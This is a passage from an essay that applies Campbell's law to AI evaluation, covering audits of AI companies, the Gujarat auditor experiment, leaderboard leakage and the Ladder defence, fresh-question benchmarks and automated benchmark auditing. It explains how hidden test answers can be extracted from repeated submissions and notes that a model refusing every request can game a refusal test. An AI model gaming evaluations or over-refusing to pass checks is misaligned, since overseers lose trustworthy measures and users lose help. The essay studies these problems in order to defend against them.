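Anthropic seems more likely to have changed its threshold for AI research because it learned from criticism than because it wanted to avoid meeting the threshold. Its February report had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and was not very close to doing so. METR objected that AI could speed up progress dangerously while people still chose the direction of the research. The July threshold covers that danger because it depends on the speed of progress rather than on whether a model can replace every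 researcher. Anthropic also declared that it had met the threshold within four months, which would be strange if it had changed the threshold to avoid meeting it.

The February change is harder to judge. Campbell's law implies that people will distort a number less when less depends on it, so a company that no longer has to stop has less reason to hide that its model is dangerous. Anthropic's November announcement is therefore weak evidence of how it would have reported the same speed-up if crossing the threshold had required it to stop. The change also makes an honest result less useful, because the company can report the danger and carry on.

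## Checks that limit the corruption

When a company both tests its own model and interprets the result, outsiders have little evidence for judging that result. Campbell saw the same weakness in government programmes. He proposed studying how people had uncovered corrupted numbers and building those safeguards into institutions. Both his examples involved contracts that paid for pupils' test gains. An outside evaluator exposed the teaching of test answers in Texarkana, and the Seattle Teachers' Union acted as a watchdog in a later experiment.

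Campbell also wanted researchers to study numbers that seemed hard to distort, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. He assumed that several imperfect indicators would be safer than one, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway, who wrote about the side effects of performance measures in 1956, doubted this. He had little evidence for any of these remedies. Researchers have since tested some of them, and they have tested the use of outside evaluators most thoroughly.

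### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. So many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

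Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They left about half of the plants in the old system, chosen at random, and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
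- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure the pollution after a random 20 per cent of audit visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, where 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

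Many false readings fell just below the legal limit, much like Washington's $49 thefts. Under the old system, 73 per cent of readings for airborne particles were in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Under the reform, the figures were 39 and 14 per cent, so some distortion remained.

Auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reform, so the improvement came from the new rules and not from a more honest group of auditors. The reform also led plants to pollute less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent.

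More frequent inspections had a weaker effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a policy report on the same experiment, gives preliminary results from plants where government inspections rose from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditor. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment and fixed fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

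### The auditors AI companies have agreed to hire

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they set dates. They are each to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work.

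The table compares these commitments with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Old system in Gujarat | Reformed system | AI companies' commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | Presumably the company |
| Does anyone re-check the work? | Seldom | Yes, after 20% of visits | Not specified |
| Does accuracy raise the auditor's pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | Not specified |

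The known parts of the AI companies' plan resemble the old system. The auditors may still report honestly. Epoch AI published a low score for o3 although OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports while depending on the company for access to its data. But an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and with only six companies in the scheme, losing one client could be costly.

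The reform would also need some changes to work for AI audits. If an auditor in Gujarat invented the readings for ten visits, there was an 89 per cent chance that engineers would re-check at least one of them. An AI auditor with one client and one report a year would face only a 20 per cent chance of a re-check. With so few audits, somebody would need to re-check all of them.

Safety judgements are also harder to re-check than pollution. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again within days, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because a regulator could fine or close them. The accord is voluntary, so even an accurate report might have less effect.

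### Rivals as watchdogs

The teachers' union in Seattle could be useful without being neutral, because its members presumably had reasons to look hard for faults in contractors who were doing teachers' work. Rival developers can provide the same scrutiny in AI. For example, researchers at Cohere and elsewhere discovered that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena, which customers could not easily have found out themselves.

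A rival has the skill and motive to investigate, and doesn't depend on the accused company for fees. It also has a reason to exaggerate, so its accusations are most useful when it publishes data that others can check. In the dispute over Arena, each side was right about some things. Rivals are least useful against a practice they share. If every large developer trains its models on questions that resemble a benchmark's, none of them gains by complaining. The evidence that rivals limit corruption is still a handful of cases, much as it was in 1976.

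### How a hidden test leaks

An organiser can keep a test's answers secret, but each score they release reveals a little about those answers. Suppose a contest has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a contestant submits several sets of random guesses. A set that scores 51 per cent matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and so does a set that scores 49 per cent once the contestant reverses every guess.

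After 100 submissions, the contestant could reverse every set of answers that scored below 50 per cent and take a majority vote on each question. The combined answers would score about 60 per cent, or about 71 per cent after 500 submissions, but the contestant would still score 50 per cent on new questions.

Kaggle, the competition website, makes this harder by limiting how often people can submit and how precisely it reports scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed limiting what each submission reveals. Their algorithm, also called the Ladder, compares each new score with the contestant's previous best:

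- If the new score is better by more than a set step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
- Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best.

Suppose a contestant's published best score is 51 and changes only when a new submission beats it by more than 3 points. Another set of random guesses would have to score above 54, and fewer than one in 150 would. Almost every submission gets the same reply, 51, so the contestant can't tell a 53 from a 47 and doesn't know which sets of guesses to reverse. A published score can rise by 3 points only about 33 times before it reaches 100, which limits how much anyone can learn, however many submissions they make.

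Blum and Hardt proved that for k submissions and n test questions, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of

(log k ÷ n)<sup>1/3</sup>

With Kaggle's method, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could therefore make its worst error ten times as large, while the limit on the Ladder's error would rise by only about a quarter.

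They also tested both methods under a deliberate attack and on real submissions from a Kaggle competition. Under the attack, scores calculated by Kaggle's method quickly became inaccurate as submissions increased, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true values. On the real submissions, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking. That competition had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent, so the result shows only that the Ladder did little harm in an honest contest.

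The protection has drawbacks. A real improvement smaller than the step doesn't count, which matters on an AI leaderboard where the best models are a point or two apart. Halving the limit on the error requires eight times as many test questions. A contestant with several accounts gets several sets of replies, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed to keep the same accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that applies the rule to each place in the ranking instead of to each team, so extra accounts don't help. Arena's rule for near-identical models, You-Rank-We-Rank, deals with a similar trick.

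The Ladder prevents contestants from tuning their answers to a hidden test. It can't stop them from practising on similar questions, and it is no use if a developer holds its own copy of the answers, as OpenAI did for most of FrontierMath.

### Fresh questions

Replacing the questions protects a test even after the old ones leak. The research team behind the LiveBench benchmark publishes its questions after using them but updates the benchmark every month, so a developer gains little by training on last month's questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* rates this as only partial protection against contamination, and notes that LiveBench depends on one team's willingness to keep working on it. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep their questions private, which protects them better, but outsiders have to trust Scale AI's choice of questions and its scoring.

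"Benchmarking is Broken" proposes combining secrecy with later inspection, in a system called PeerBench:

1. Contributors write secret questions and publish a hash of each one, a short code that would change if anyone altered the question.
2. Every model takes the test in the same sealed computing environment.
3. After each round, the organisers retire some of the questions and may release them. Anyone can then compare a released question with its hash and judge whether it was fair.
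4. The organisers never use a released question for a new score.

PeerBench exists as a prototype, and the proposal gives no measurements of how well it prevents cheating. It would need a steady supply of good questions and people to review them. Companies that keep their models private would also have to agree to run them in somebody else's system.

New questions may also be harder or easier than the ones they replace. The rebuilt ImageNet test, for instance, was probably slightly harder than the original. An organiser can correct for this by retesting some older models, but only while their developers still make them available.

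The way an organiser picks new questions can also favour some models. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that a chosen group of existing models had failed. "Benchmarking is Broken" argues that this unfairly lowers those models' scores relative to those of newer models. In an extreme case, two models, A and B, each solve half of all possible questions, and the organiser keeps only those that A solved and B failed. A then scores 100 per cent and B scores zero.

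When a test uses new questions of a familiar type, developers can still have their models practise that type beforehand. Giving every model the same practice before the test is a better remedy.

### When several numbers help

A composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, reduces the reward for cheating on any one benchmark. If a developer raises its score on one of ten benchmarks by 20 points, a simple average rises by only 2. If it practises for all ten and gains 5 points on each, the average rises by 5. A composite therefore protects against a leak in one test much better than against broad practice for tests. Developers may also start aiming for the composite, and it misses any weakness that none of its benchmarks measure.

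Ridgway's doubt is justified when the same behaviour improves every indicator. In Blau's employment office, managers could have rated staff on both how many cases they handled and how many people they placed in jobs. The second rating would have discouraged staff from interviewing people too hastily to find them jobs. But staff could still have done well on both ratings by choosing the applicants who were easiest to place.

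Indicators work better together when dishonestly improving one makes another worse. A model that refuses every request will get a perfect score on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, but fail a test of whether it answers harmless ones. Seidman and Couzens used a similar link in Washington, where a theft that the police downgraded to below $50 moved from one count to another. Such pairs can expose a shift between categories, but not a crime that the police never recorded.

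Some of the most useful evidence may be qualitative. Campbell advised evaluators to collect the opinions of a programme's staff and clients systematically and, if these contradicted the figures, to treat the figures as suspect until they understood why. OpenAI did the opposite with its 2025 GPT-4o update, trusting a favourable user trial over its expert testers' unease. To follow Campbell's advice, OpenAI would have had to delay the release to investigate a vague complaint, and many such complaints would presumably prove unfounded.

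### Auditing the benchmarks

A benchmark can mislead people even if every developer behaves well, because some of its tasks may be faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that looked for such faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and read each task's instructions, software and grading rules. In one kind of fault, a task's only instruction is to "sort the records", but the grader accepts just one order, which the instruction doesn't specify.

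The agent reported major faults, serious enough to make a task unsolvable, in 25.7 per cent of tasks. The share varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 13.2% |

The agent made mistakes too. Human reviewers checked a sample of 56 of its major findings, fully agreeing with 73 per cent and at least partly with 91 per cent. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of AI agents, had independently identified 21 problems, and a version of the audit that also examined records of models attempting the tasks found only 14 of them. False alarms and missed faults may therefore roughly cancel out in the overall figure, though these checks covered only a few of the benchmarks.

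Faulty tasks can affect decisions. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with reported faults, average performance rose by 9.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. On a safety test, faulty tasks could hide a dangerous capability. If 40 of the 100 tasks in a test of weapons knowledge are impossible, no model can score above 60, so a threshold of 65 would never lead to extra precautions.

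This kind of audit finds bad measurement, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose. It won't reveal whether a developer trained on the answers or withheld a poor result. It could also let developers report selectively, by removing "faulty" tasks after seeing which ones their models failed. The organiser should therefore decide which tasks to remove before testing new models. Using Claude to audit tests that rank Claude against its rivals is also a conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that it favoured its maker, but repeating the audit with another company's model would be a simple check.

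### Separating the number from the people it judges

Campbell thought people could trust Chicago's census because hardly anyone had used it for political decisions. That can't explain why they could trust the cost-of-living index, which he described as a regular part of political decision-making. Both may be trustworthy because the people judged by the figures don't produce them. A statistical agency collects the prices that may embarrass a government, whereas police officers classify the crimes that count against them. In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful once the plants no longer chose or paid them, which supports this explanation.

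A test is also less likely to be corrupted when little depends on its results, which Dee and Jacob relied on in their study of No Child Left Behind. An AI evaluator could do the same by regularly testing models on a private sample of tasks and keeping the results out of rankings and release decisions. The evaluator could then compare these results with the published scores to see how inflated the published scores were. The protection would weaken if companies or customers began to base decisions on the private results.

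Campbell also wanted evaluators to judge programmes and policies instead of individual people, because people whose careers were at stake would sabotage the evaluation. A company could follow this advice by using hidden check questions to compare sets of instructions or time limits, but not to decide which raters to dismiss. Raters would have less reason to game the checks, but the company would need another way to deal with careless work. The advice is much harder to apply to a public benchmark, since a model's score is also a judgement on the company that sells it.
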